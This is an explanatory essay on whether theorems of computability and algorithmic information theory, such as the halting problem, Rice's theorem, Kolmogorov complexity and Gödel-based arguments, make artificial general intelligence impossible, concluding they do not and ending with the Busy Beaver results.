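# Are Computability Limits a Practical Barrier to Building General Intelligence?

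## What do the theorems about uncomputable functions and incompressible data say?

Computability theory studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. Algorithmic information theory, which grew out of it in the 1960s, studies how briefly a procedure can describe a given piece of data. Impossibility theorems from these fields show that most functions have no short description, some have no program of any length, and no program can find the shortest description of every possible piece of data. These theorems apply to every AI system that runs on a computer.

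Some writers hold that the theorems about uncomputable functions and incompressible data rule out artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system competent across at least as wide a range of tasks as a person. Others reply that such a system needs only partial or approximate descriptions of a highly structured world, and that the real obstacles are optimisation, decision-making and control. Much of this dispute depends on words such as "all" and "some", so the exact statements of the theorems matter.

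### Functions and programs

In mathematics, a function is any assignment of outputs to inputs. "Add one" is a function on the whole numbers. An endless list of yeses and noes, one for each whole number, is also a function, even if the list follows no rule. A program is a finite set of instructions, and a function is computable if some program gives the right output for every input in finite time.

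Proving that no program can compute a function requires a precise definition of a program. Turing (1936) gave one in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. Turing's machine has a finite number of internal states and a long tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. Its current state and what it scans determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. The program is the finite table that lists these rules.

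Turing argued that such a machine can do any calculation a person can do by rote on paper, since a person can also take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance and has only a limited number of distinguishable states of mind. The Church-Turing thesis is the general claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* covers it in detail. Because of this thesis, a theorem about this simple device also applies to Python scripts and neural networks on graphics chips. Turing also designed a universal machine, which reads another machine's table from its tape and imitates that machine, much as an ordinary computer runs software.

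Some functions cannot be computed by any program, because there are more functions than programs. Turing showed how to code each program's table of instructions as a whole number, so all programs fit on one numbered list. No such list can contain every yes-or-no function on the whole numbers. Given any list of these functions, we can define a new one whose answer on input n is the opposite of the nth function's answer on n. The new function differs from every function on the list for at least one input, so it is not on the list.

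### The halting problem

That argument proves that uncomputable functions exist but gives no interesting example. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Turing proved that a closely related problem is uncomputable, that of deciding whether a machine keeps printing digits forever. The name "halting problem" came later, from Martin Davis according to Wikipedia's *Halting problem*. The modern proof takes four steps.

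1. Suppose there is a program H that always finishes and correctly reports, for every program p and every input x, whether p halts on x.
2. Use H to build a second program, D. Given the text of a program p, D runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text. If H reports that p halts, D goes into an endless loop. If H reports that p runs for ever, D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. If H reports that D halts, D loops. If H reports that D loops, D halts.
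4. H is wrong either way, so no such H exists.

More computing power does not help, because the contradiction does not depend on speed. A yes-or-no problem like this one is called undecidable because no single program answers it correctly on all inputs. Undecidability is a property of the problem over its whole infinite collection of inputs. Zhang (2026) points out in *What AI Cannot Solve* that limits of this kind leave many individual instances solvable. In fact, for any one program and input, a correct answering program trivially exists, because either the program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" is right.

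Half of the halting problem is easy. If a program eventually stops, running it will show that it does. But while it is still running, waiting cannot show whether it will run forever or stop tomorrow. Problems with this asymmetry are called "semidecidable", a term that *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) explains for physicists.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. He proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property. Rice's theorem applies to properties such as "prints 7 when given 0" and "sorts every list correctly", but not to properties of the program's text alone, such as "is more than a thousand characters long".

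The proof turns any supposed checker into a solver for the halting problem. An appendix to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives it in general form, and one example carries the idea. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether that program squares its input. Take a program p and an input x, and write a new program that does the following with any number y: first run p on x and throw away the result, then return y squared. If p halts on x, the new program is a squaring program. If p never halts, the new program never returns anything. So the checker's verdict on the new program reveals whether p halts on x, which no program can reveal in general. Any other property works the same way, with a program that has the property in place of the squaring step. (If a program that never returns anything already has the property,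 a program that lacks it goes there instead.)

Rice's theorem limits what an algorithm can determine about the behavior of arbitrary programs, which is why writers on AI safety apply it to verifying AI systems. It does not limit the ability to write programs. For example, a programmer can write a program that squares numbers and prove that it is correct.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a program can print it with a short loop and the twenty or so bits needed to write the number one million. A record of a million coin tosses usually can't be printed by a program much shorter than one that contains the whole record. Any string can be printed by a program that contains it, so K(x) never exceeds the length of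 x by more than a fixed amount. A string is incompressible if no program appreciably shorter than the string outputs it.

The definition depends on a choice of programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that K measured in U and K measured in V differ by at most c for every string. The proof puts an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of the shortest V-program for x. The result is a U-program for x that is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, compares this to a self-extracting archive, which includes its own decompression program. However, *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice. The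 choice of language can therefore dominate the results for short strings, though it matters little for very long ones.

Simple counting shows that compressible strings are rare. There are 2^n strings of n bits. A program that saves at least k bits on one of them has at most n − k bits, and there are only 2^(n−k+1) − 1 such programs. Each prints at most one string, so the share of n-bit strings that compress by k bits or more is below 2^(1−k). Whatever the length, fewer than one string in 512 compresses by ten bits or more, and fewer than one in 2^99 by a hundred or more. Shen gives the example of a company advertising software that shrinks every sufficiently long file to 90% of its size or less. The software can't work as advertised because there are too few short files for each long file to have its own compressed version. Real compression software works because the files people keep are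 far from typical strings.

K is also uncomputable. Suppose a 50,000-bit program P calculated K(x) for every x. A search program could then use P to go through all strings in order of length and print the first one whose complexity exceeds 1,000,000. Such a string exists, by the counting argument. The search program consists of P, a short loop and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits to write, so it is well under 100,000 bits long. Yet it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. The same contradiction arises for a longer P, because doubling the threshold adds only one bit to the search program. Shen traces the idea to the Berry paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest natural number that cannot be defined by twelve English words" defines that number in twelve words. The notebook page *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) gives an even shorter version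 of the proof, credited to Nohre, that uses the search program's own length as the threshold.

Gregory Chaitin applied the same argument to mathematical proof. If a program can list all the theorems of a formal theory, such as arithmetic or set theory, and all of them are true, then there is a constant c such that the theory proves no statement of the form "K(x) > n" with n at or above c. Otherwise a short program could search the theorems for one stating that some x has enormous complexity and print that x, contradicting the theorem. Shen's rough estimate is that c is at most 100,000 for most natural choices of theory and language. If a coin is tossed a million times, the chance that the sequence of results has complexity 100,000 or less is below 2^(−899,999), yet neither arithmetic nor set theory can prove that its complexity is higher. Chaitin also treated the complexity of a theory as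 a measure of the theory's power. Van Lambalgen, Fallis and Raatikainen have criticized that interpretation, as *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) records.

A search can still approximate K(x) from above by running all short programs briefly, then more programs for longer, and so on without end, while recording the length of the shortest program found so far that prints x and halts. This figure never rises, and after some finite time it equals K(x). But there is no general way to tell when that has happened, because a shorter program may still be running and, by the halting problem, no general method can determine whether it will end by printing x. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that one can always obtain upper bounds by exhibiting a program but cannot in general certify that a program is the shortest. This is a serious limitation for anyone who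 needs the minimum, but it hardly matters to someone who only wants a shorter description than the one they have. Solomonoff induction and AIXI, two famous idealisations in AI theory, do need something like the full search over programs, and both are uncomputable. Solomonoff induction predicts by weighting every program by its shortness, and AIXI is an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff induction to plan.

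### A finite example

The halting problem and the uncomputability of Kolmogorov complexity both involve infinitely many inputs. Every function on a finite set of inputs is computable, because a program can contain the table of answers, so the only remaining question is how long the program has to be.

Consider yes-or-no functions of 20 bits. Each function assigns one bit to each of the 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible inputs, so its full table is a string of 1,048,576 bits, a small file of 128 kilobytes. There are 2^1,048,576 such functions, but fewer than 2^1,000,000 programs shorter than a million bits. So fewer than one function in 2^48,576, a number with more than 14,000 digits, has a program shorter than a million bits, even though a million bits is less than 5% shorter than the full table.

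The exceptions include most of the 20-bit functions that anyone has had a reason to name. For example, a few lines of code can check whether the input has more ones than zeros, whether it is a prime number, or whether its first ten bits match its last ten.

Incompressible functions of 20 bits pose no practical problem, because the table fits on any device. At 300 bits, the size of a 20-by-15-pixel black-and-white image, the table has about 2 × 10^90 entries, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Every function of 300 bits is computable because a finite table can list its outputs, but no physical object could hold the program for a typical one. Incompressibility is therefore the more worrying limit in practice, since uncomputability arises only when there are infinitely many possible inputs, and the typical table doubles in length with each added bit.

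### Three meanings of "general intelligence"

Whether these theorems are an obstacle to AGI depends on what "AGI" means. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) reviews the usual one-sentence definitions and argues that none of them identifies a coherent theoretical property.

One definition of general intelligence is universal problem solving, or success on every conceivable task. No program can meet it, because tasks can encode instances of the halting problem. Majumdar adds that if someone narrows the class of tasks until success becomes possible, the definition then depends entirely on which tasks were kept. A related slogan, the ability to learn anything from data, conflicts with the no free lunch theorems, which show that all learners do equally well on average over every possible function.

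Another definition of general intelligence is performance within the human range. Majumdar dismisses it as a "sociological comparison" because people differ, nobody has fixed the list of tasks, and humans routinely fail at things machines do easily, such as large-scale arithmetic. This objection seems too strict here. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reports the computer scientist Stuart C. Shapiro's remark that human-level intelligence is a range and that an AGI only has to fall within it. Even if the range is vague, a system can clearly fall inside or outside it. The theorems would exclude a machine from this range only if people did something that no program can do, and none of the theorems includes that claim.

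Majumdar's own proposal makes general intelligence relative to a distribution of tasks. The statement to evaluate is AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the agent, T a family of tasks, μ a probability distribution over those tasks, Π a measure of performance and B a budget of computing, memory, data, time and tool use. Nine axioms spell it out, among them adaptivity, transfer between tasks and robustness. The basic one is breadth:

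P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, for a task τ drawn from μ.

Majumdar's definition requires an agent to reach the pass mark θ on all but a share δ of the tasks it is likely to meet. A worst-case definition would require the pass mark on every task in T, so no agent could meet it if T contained even one impossible task. Under Majumdar's definition, an agent can qualify even if it never passes infinitely many tasks, including undecidable ones, provided they turn up rarely enough.

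The drawback is that the status depends on μ. Majumdar proves that if an agent fails on any task at all, mixing in more of that task can produce a nearby distribution under which the agent loses its breadth. Sets of tasks that allow this are "cliff sets". The paper overstates the theorem when it describes the required shift as arbitrarily small, because the proof uses a shift larger than δ. An agent that fails 1% of its tasks under a 5% tolerance stays within the tolerance until failing tasks replace about 4% of the mix. The demand that people name their distribution is fair, but it gives no reason to think that a system competent on the distribution of human work is impossible.

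### From the theorems to "AGI is impossible"

*The Infinite Choice Barrier* (Schlereth, 2025) makes the argument for impossibility very directly. Schlereth defines AGI as an algorithmic system with "universal cognitive competence", which he treats as equivalent to performing all cognitive tasks at or above human level. The central theorem is that for any computable policy and any margin of error, there is some problem on which the policy misses the best answer by at least that margin. The proof appeals to Rice's theorem. Schlereth argues that being near-optimal on all problems is a non-trivial property of policies, that it is therefore undecidable, and that no policy can therefore have it.

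The last step is a mistake because a program can have a property even if no program can decide which programs have it, as the squaring example shows. Even if the theorem were true, it would yield only one bad problem somewhere in an infinite space, with no indication that a person or a useful machine would ever need to solve it.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reach the same conclusion without relying on the theorems. They argue that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system like the human organism, because mathematics captures such systems only partially and approximately. They explicitly do not claim that the dynamics of a complex system are uncomputable once known. Replying to their earlier book, Rapaport objected that the argument must also assume that the kinds of model now known are the only ones possible. He added that a perfect model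 may not be necessary.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, reports a similar gap in a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that learning a human-like AI from data is intractable. On Guerzhoy's reading, the proof shows that such systems cannot learn some functions, but it leaves open whether human-level language is one of them.

No program works for all functions, but this does not imply, as the disputed argument claims, that no program works for the functions intelligence needs. Similarly, the lack of a key for every lock does not mean that no key opens all the doors in one building. The argument also needs a premise about which functions intelligence requires. In the version based on uncomputability, the premise is that some of these functions have no program. In the version based on incompressibility, it is that these functions resemble functions picked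 at random, and so have no description short enough to store.

*AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)* (Schlereth, posting as ICBTheory, 2025) explicitly states the second premise: "Most real-world problems are fundamentally incompressible." The counting theorem cannot support this premise, because the theorem covers strings in which every bit is a fair coin toss, and whether real-world problems resemble such strings is an empirical question.

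## Can people do what the theorems forbid machines to do?

The theorems about programs would rule out a machine with all human abilities if people could do something that no program can do. Philosophers and mathematicians have argued since the 1950s that people can, mostly based on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Schlereth's argument that AGI is impossible depends on the same premise, because without it, the argument would also rule out human intelligence.

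### Turing's mathematical objection

Turing (1950) discussed an early version of this argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his paper on whether machines can think, and called it "the mathematical objection". Suppose a computer with unlimited memory answers yes-or-no questions. Someone describes a second machine to it and asks whether that machine will ever answer "Yes" to any question. If the second machine has a certain simple relation to the first, the first either gives the wrong answer or never answers. A person who has followed the proof knows that any answer the first machine gives will be wrong, and so seems to know something the machine cannot.

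Turing replied that this objection assumes, without proof, that no such limits apply to the human mind. People often give wrong answers too. A person who finds a question that one machine gets wrong has not beaten all machines, because another machine may answer it correctly. People also show no general talent for questions of this kind. A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem will run forever, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that it will.

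### Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument

A formal system is a list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write an arithmetical sentence, G(F), that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation, then F does not prove G(F), so G(F) is true. F itself can prove that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, but Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. So a person can use this argument to learn that G(F) is true, which F cannot prove, only if the person knows that F is consistent.

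Hipólito (2014), in *Godel on the mathematician's mind and Turing Machine*, traces the argument from this theorem against machine minds to a 1958 book by Nagel and Newman. The best-known version of the argument comes from the philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*. It has four steps.

1. A machine has a fixed, finite set of basic operations and starting assumptions, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
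2. If F is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
3. A person can see that G(F) is true.
4. So this machine is not a complete model of the mind, and the same reasoning works against any other machine.

An engineer could add G(F) to the machine's axioms, but that makes a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever follows some finite rule, so it has one too. Lucas told Turing's supporters that they have to name a single machine that can do everything a mind can do, and that he could then find a true sentence that this machine can't prove. He said his argument doesn't require one person to beat all machines at once.

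Lucas can win this game only if step 3 holds for every machine, so he would have to know that the machine's system is consistent even when the machine is as complicated as a human brain. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, argues that Lucas's argument fails here, because there is no reason to think that a person could tell whether such a system is consistent by looking at it. Lucas admitted that there is no absolute proof of consistency, but he argued that a mind may still assert its own consistency on informal grounds, partly because thought would otherwise be impossible. However, a person can trust their own reasoning on informal grounds without knowing that some enormous program is consistent.

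An early reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1962), compared his argument to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". The sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", usually credited to the philosopher C. H. Whiteley, puts Lucas in the same position as the machines in his argument. Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself. Nobody would conclude from this that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

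Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people may be inconsistent machines, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to them. Lucas answered that people are fallible but not inconsistent. He argued that an inconsistent formal system proves every statement, while people reject most statements and withdraw a contradiction when they notice it.

That is a reasonable distinction, but machines can be fallible in the same way. Turing had distinguished "errors of functioning", in which the hardware departs from its design, from "errors of conclusion", in which a machine works as designed but produces a false statement. A machine that generalises from experience will sometimes make errors of conclusion. Lucas held that Gödel's method also defeats a machine that provisionally adopts unproved statements and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. But Gödel's theorem applies to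 sets of statements that some program can list, and the statements that survive endless revision need not form such a set. Step 1 therefore does not hold for every machine that can revise its conclusions.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle. But Lucas accepted that machines could simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour and outdo people at many tasks. He also allowed that a very complicated artefact might "begin to have a mind of its own", though he would then no longer call it a machine. A system that cannot prove one peculiar sentence about itself could still do the whole range of human work competently.

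### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel argued more cautiously in a 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number solutions of equations that no human mind could solve. If human mathematical ability matched that of some consistent machine, people could not settle that machine's Gödel sentence, which mathematicians can restate as a problem of this kind. Gödel favoured the first alternative, but he regarded it as established only that at least one of the two must hold. Lucas needs to rule out the second, and Gödel's theorem does not do that.

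### Penrose's two arguments

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that mathematical thought does not follow an algorithm. In the first book he reasoned that such an algorithm would have to be too obscure for anyone to confirm that it was correct, whereas mathematicians accept a proof only when they can reduce each step to something obvious. This confuses the steps of a proof with the steps a brain takes to check it, since a reader can find a proof clear without knowing how their brain checks it.

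*Shadows of the Mind* gives a more careful version of the argument. Suppose a formal system F captures human mathematical reasoning. Penrose argued that people could recognise each of F's axioms as true and each of its rules as valid, and so could see that F is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Chalmers replied that F might be a simulation of an entire brain. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the resulting rules may be as complicated as the original program, and nobody could judge their validity by inspection.

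Penrose's second argument avoids this problem because nobody has to inspect F. In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) restated it roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that F captures every method of mathematical proof available to humans, or "I am F" for short.
2. Those methods are sound, so F is sound. Adding the true statement "I am F" produces a larger system, F′, that is also sound.
3. So if I am F, then G(F′) is true.
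4. F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But I have just derived G(F′) from the assumption that I am F, which is exactly the kind of reasoning F′ should contain.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers considered this argument much better than Lucas's. Drawing on discussions with Daryl McCullough, he traced the contradiction to step 2, where the reasoner relies on the soundness of its own methods. Being certain of its own soundness leads the reasoner to a contradiction even without F. Let S be the sentence "I do not believe S", which a reasoner can construct with ordinary arithmetic whether or not it is a computer. Suppose the reasoner can draw simple inferences and knows what it believes. It can work out that believing S would make it inconsistent. So if it is consistent, it does not believe S, and S is true. If it is also certain that it is consistent, it concludes that S is true. It then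 believes S and knows that it does, which contradicts S.

Penrose answered that his argument needs soundness only for statements that a given computation never halts, and S is not a statement of this form. He described an ideal reasoner that asserts that a computation never halts exactly when this is true, and that can trust its own assertions without contradiction. This answers the charge that self-trust is always incoherent. But the ideal reasoner can solve the halting problem, so it is not a computer, and its coherence is no evidence that people resemble it. Penrose also accepted technical corrections from the logician Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, and said that none affected his reasoning.

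Step 2 still requires human methods of proof to be sound. Penrose's "I" is an idealised mathematician whose underlying competence is sound, but an AGI would only have to match real mathematicians, who make mistakes.

### The Infinite Choice Barrier

Schlereth (2025) presents the Infinite Choice Barrier as a proof in three parts, covering computability, information theory and complexity. In the first, Schlereth uses Rice's theorem to argue that a system cannot decide from within whether its own "frame", meaning its symbols and rules, is adequate. In the second, Schlereth states that entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty, becomes infinite in some situations with extreme outcomes. In the third, Schlereth uses Chaitin's theorem to argue that no algorithm can recognise an insight outside its frame. Schlereth added a formalisation in the proof checker Coq in 2026. Such a check confirms that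 conclusions follow from the stated definitions and assumptions, but not that these fit real machines and problems.

According to *The Infinite Choice Barrier*, an algorithm cannot form a new frame because it can only use the symbols and rules it already has, so an AI that knew only Newton's physics, for example, could never arrive at Einstein's idea that time is relative. But existing symbols can be combined to express new ideas. Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity used the ordinary alphabet and existing mathematical notation. Fixed rules are no obstacle either. Turing's universal machine has one fixed table of rules, yet it can run any program in coded form, including programs that use other symbols and rules. A simple program could even print every possible text of a given length, including a paper on relativity.

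The hard part is telling which of these texts is worth keeping. Schlereth applied Chaitin's theorem to this problem in a July 2025 Hacker News discussion, reproduced on the site frontpage. He argued that a system cannot prove that its representation is the simplest one, and therefore cannot know that it has found a reusable concept. The second claim does not follow from the first. Physicists learn that a theory is reusable by comparing its new predictions with measurements, without ever proving that no shorter theory exists. A program that receives data can do the same. *Paradigms for computation* criticises the old picture of a computer as a fixed program that "ran in a dark room", since computers can also take in a continual stream of input and adapt to it. Rice's theorem rules out a program that judges every possible frame correctly, but nobody has shown that people can do that.

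The argument from entropy concerns heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme outcomes are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In a power law, the chance that an outcome exceeds x falls in proportion to x^(−α). The variance is infinite when α is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. Schlereth concludes that when the mean is infinite, inference fails and learning cannot converge.

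The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with α equal to 1, is a counterexample. It has no finite variance and no mean. Because it has no mean, the average of 10,000 observations estimates the centre of the curve no better than a single observation does. But the median of those observations has a typical error of less than 2% of the curve's half-width, and the error keeps shrinking as more data arrive. When the variance is infinite but the mean is finite, averages still converge on the mean, though more slowly than usual. An infinite average payoff does cause problems for decisions based on averages, for people as much as for machines.

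The entropy of a power law doesn't become infinite either. For a power law that starts at 1, it is 1 + 1/α − ln α nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which is finite for every positive α and equals 2 when α is 1. If a language model chooses each token, or piece of text, from a vocabulary of 100,000, the entropy of the next token cannot exceed 17 bits.

Schlereth also holds that in these situations more information increases uncertainty. In a June 2025 discussion, also on frontpage, one critic objected that Shannon's entropy measures uncertainty in data and has no bearing on whether an agent can invent new concepts. Schlereth answered that he had extended the measure to cases in which the set of possibilities is itself unstable. New information can reveal new options, and a patient who learns of ten more treatments may be less sure which one to choose. But the patient can still choose, and so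 can a program. In one of Schlereth's examples, an imaginary AI keeps finding new considerations about a delicate personal question and never answers it, though another critic pointed out that ChatGPT just gives an answer.

As evidence, Schlereth cited *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 Apple study in which the reasoning models of the time failed as puzzles became more complex. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. A program of a few lines solves it for any number of discs, so the models' failures on it cannot come from uncomputability, incompressibility or infinite entropy.

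Schlereth argues that "you can't generalize from what can't be compressed". This is roughly right, because old cases don't help with a new one if they have nothing in common with it. But it applies to every learner with a finite memory, including people. If questions of social meaning were incompressible, as Schlereth claims, people could handle only the cases they had memorised.

### The argument from human intelligence

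The first reply in the July discussion was "How is your brain doing it then?" Schlereth explained the reasoning behind this question in a response on frontpage.

1. The brain obeys the laws of physics.
2. The laws of physics are computable in principle.
3. So the brain is computable.
4. So human-level general intelligence is computable.

Schlereth rejected step 3 because simulating a thing is different from having it. Simulated water is not wet, and a simulated fridge does not cool beer. This is true of physical effects but not of answers. A simulated calculator gives real sums, and a correct proof from a simulated mathematician is a correct proof. The simulation might lack consciousness, but general intelligence, in the sense of competence, does not require it. Schlereth added that a machine could simulate Einstein's discovery only after Einstein had made it. That would be true of a recording,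 but a brain simulation would run forward from an earlier state that did not contain the discovery.

Schlereth answered the objection that humans are finite too by saying that people are not "symbol-bound" and that they act before they fully understand a situation. A program can also act early. One commenter noted that it can give a random answer when its budget runs out. It could instead give its best answer so far. People who act early are sometimes wrong, so they are not an exception to theorems about methods that are always right. Schlereth denied that people are "magic", but if human abilities come from physical processes, he has to show that no program could reproduce their results, and his three barriers do not show this.

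A more consistent way to resist the argument is to deny step 2, as Penrose does. He holds that no computation can properly simulate the brain's physical action, and suggests that the brain uses quantum gravity in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Ordinary quantum mechanics would not be enough, because a conventional computer can simulate any quantum computer, though sometimes only with an enormous amount of computation. Chalmers sees little reason to accept that physics is uncomputable if the arguments from Gödel's theorem fail. Landgrebe and Smith's objection that nobody can model the brain well enough does not depend on uncomputable physics.

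A machine with human abilities also would not have to copy a brain exactly. Turing considered the objection that a digital computer works in discrete steps, while the nervous system is continuous, so a small error about one nerve impulse can have large effects. He compared the brain to a differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine. A digital computer could not predict exactly what value the analyser would give for π, but if it picked 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 or 3.16 at random with suitable probabilities, a questioner would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. Similarly, an AGI's answers need to be as good as a person's, but they don't have to match those of any particular person.

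If brains compute, then the theorems apply to them too, and human intelligence shows that a system bound by the theorems can reach human-level ability. If Penrose is right that brains use noncomputable physics, the human example does not show that digital computers can reach that level, though engineers might still build a machine that uses the same physics. Either way, the human example does not establish that a particular method, such as training larger language models, will succeed. Natural selection took billions of years to produce the human brain, which gives little indication of how much data, computing power or time another method would need.

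## Can undecidable problems be solved in the cases people care about?

Few people need a method that settles every case of the halting problem. A programmer wants to know whether one particular program will finish, and a mathematician wants to know whether one particular statement is true. The undecidability theorems don't determine how many of these cases an algorithm can settle.

### Programs that may answer "I don't know"

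The halting problem is undecidable, which means that no program can answer every case correctly. But it is easy to write a program that is never wrong if it may decline to answer. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, calls such a program a three-way tester. It answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and every "yes" or "no" must be correct. For example, a tester can run the given program for up to a million steps. If the program stops, the tester answers "yes". If the program returns to the same point in its code with the same memory contents, it will loop forever, so the tester answers "no". Otherwise the tester answers "I don't know".

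By Turing's proof, every three-way tester has at least one input that it can't settle. But that input has a correct answer, so there is a second tester that gives it and otherwise copies the first. The second tester has an unsettled input of its own, and so does every later tester patched this way. Valmari concludes that every tester fails on infinitely many inputs, although for each input there is a tester that settles it. Nobody can fully automate the patching, because a program that added every correct patch would amount to a tester with no unsettled inputs.

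### Almost all programs, in one model

How often a tester has to answer "I don't know" depends on which programs it is given. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013; first published in 2006) proves that, for one common type of Turing machine, a fast algorithm correctly determines whether the machine halts for a share of all n-state machines that approaches 100% as n grows. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls such problems "almost decidable" and shows that some of them are undecidable.

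The machines in the theorem have a tape with a left end, and the head starts there. If a machine's table of rules is filled in at random, the machine is equally likely to move left or right whenever it enters a state for the first time, so its early moves resemble a series of coin tosses. Half of all machines fall off the tape on the first step. A random walk like this eventually reaches the left edge with probability one, and a machine with many states will probably get there before it repeats a state. The algorithm runs each machine for n steps and checks the result. Hamkins and Miasnikov count falling off as not halting, so the answer is nearly always "no".

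The theorem is much weaker than it sounds, because almost all the machines it settles are trivial. The proof also fails if the tape is endless in both directions, because there is no edge to fall off. For every type of Turing machine, Hamkins and Miasnikov could show only that an algorithm can settle about 13.5% of cases. These are the machines with no instruction to halt. If a machine has n states besides the halt state, each of the 2n entries in its table avoids the halt state with probability n/(n + 1), and (n/(n + 1))^(2n) approaches 1/e², or about 0.135, as n grows. They also warned that if programs with syntax errors count as programs, almost every C++ program is trivial too.

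Valmari calls this kind of thing "an anomaly stealing the result". By contrast, he proved that for C++ programs without comments, paired with input files and running with unlimited memory, the share of cases that any three-way tester leaves unsettled stays above some positive constant once the cases are long enough. The constant in the proof is 256^(−m−1), where m is the length in bytes of a certain program that contains the tester, so it can be extremely small. If m is 1,000, the guaranteed minimum share is less than one case in 10^2,410. Neither theorem is much use to a programmer, because people don't write programs at random.

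### Termination provers

People who write a program usually have some reason to think it will finish, and automatic termination provers look for such a reason. The standard method is to find a quantity that falls by at least one on every pass through a loop and can never drop below a fixed limit. For example, if a loop subtracts 3 from a whole number x while x is positive, x is such a quantity. These provers are three-way testers because they may answer "maybe". Researchers have compared them in a regular competition since 2004. In the 2000s, researchers at Microsoft built a prover called Terminator to check that Windows device drivers don't hang.

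A short program can still be hard to analyse. One example is a loop that halves x if x is even, replaces x with 3x + 1 if x is odd, and stops when x reaches 1. Starting from 27, x rises to 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1, so no obvious quantity falls on every pass. The Collatz conjecture states that this loop stops for every positive whole number.

### The Busy Beaver numbers

Another way to measure how far such methods reach is to try them on every program of a given size. In 1962 Tibor Radó defined a sequence that makes this possible. The nth Busy Beaver number, S(n), is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with n states and two symbols takes when started on a blank tape. Anyone who knows S(n) can tell whether every n-state, two-symbol machine halts on a blank tape by running each one for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop.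 So no program computes S(n) for every n.

Mathematicians can still find individual values. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present", and Allen Brady, who later settled it, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value for five. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports the proof that S(5) is 47,176,870. An online collaboration of mostly amateur researchers worked on the proof for two years, and in 2024 a contributor known as mxdys completed it in the proof assistant Coq.

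There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines. Treating machines as the same if they differ only in the names of their states or in rules they never use leaves 181,385,789. The proof runs each of these through a series of programs called deciders, which return "halts", "doesn't halt" or "unknown". Most deciders look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, includes no halting one, and is closed, so that a step from any configuration in the set leads to one in the set. A machine with such a set never halts. The deciders settled all but 13 machines, and people wrote individual proofs for those. One of the 13, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a repeating pattern.

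The six-state case is much harder. One six-state machine, Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly replaces the current number x with 3x/2 if x is even, or (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It halts if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, and a probabilistic estimate puts the chance that Antihydra ever halts below 1 in 10^224,000,000. But nobody has proved that it never halts, and its rule resembles the unsolved Collatz problem. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

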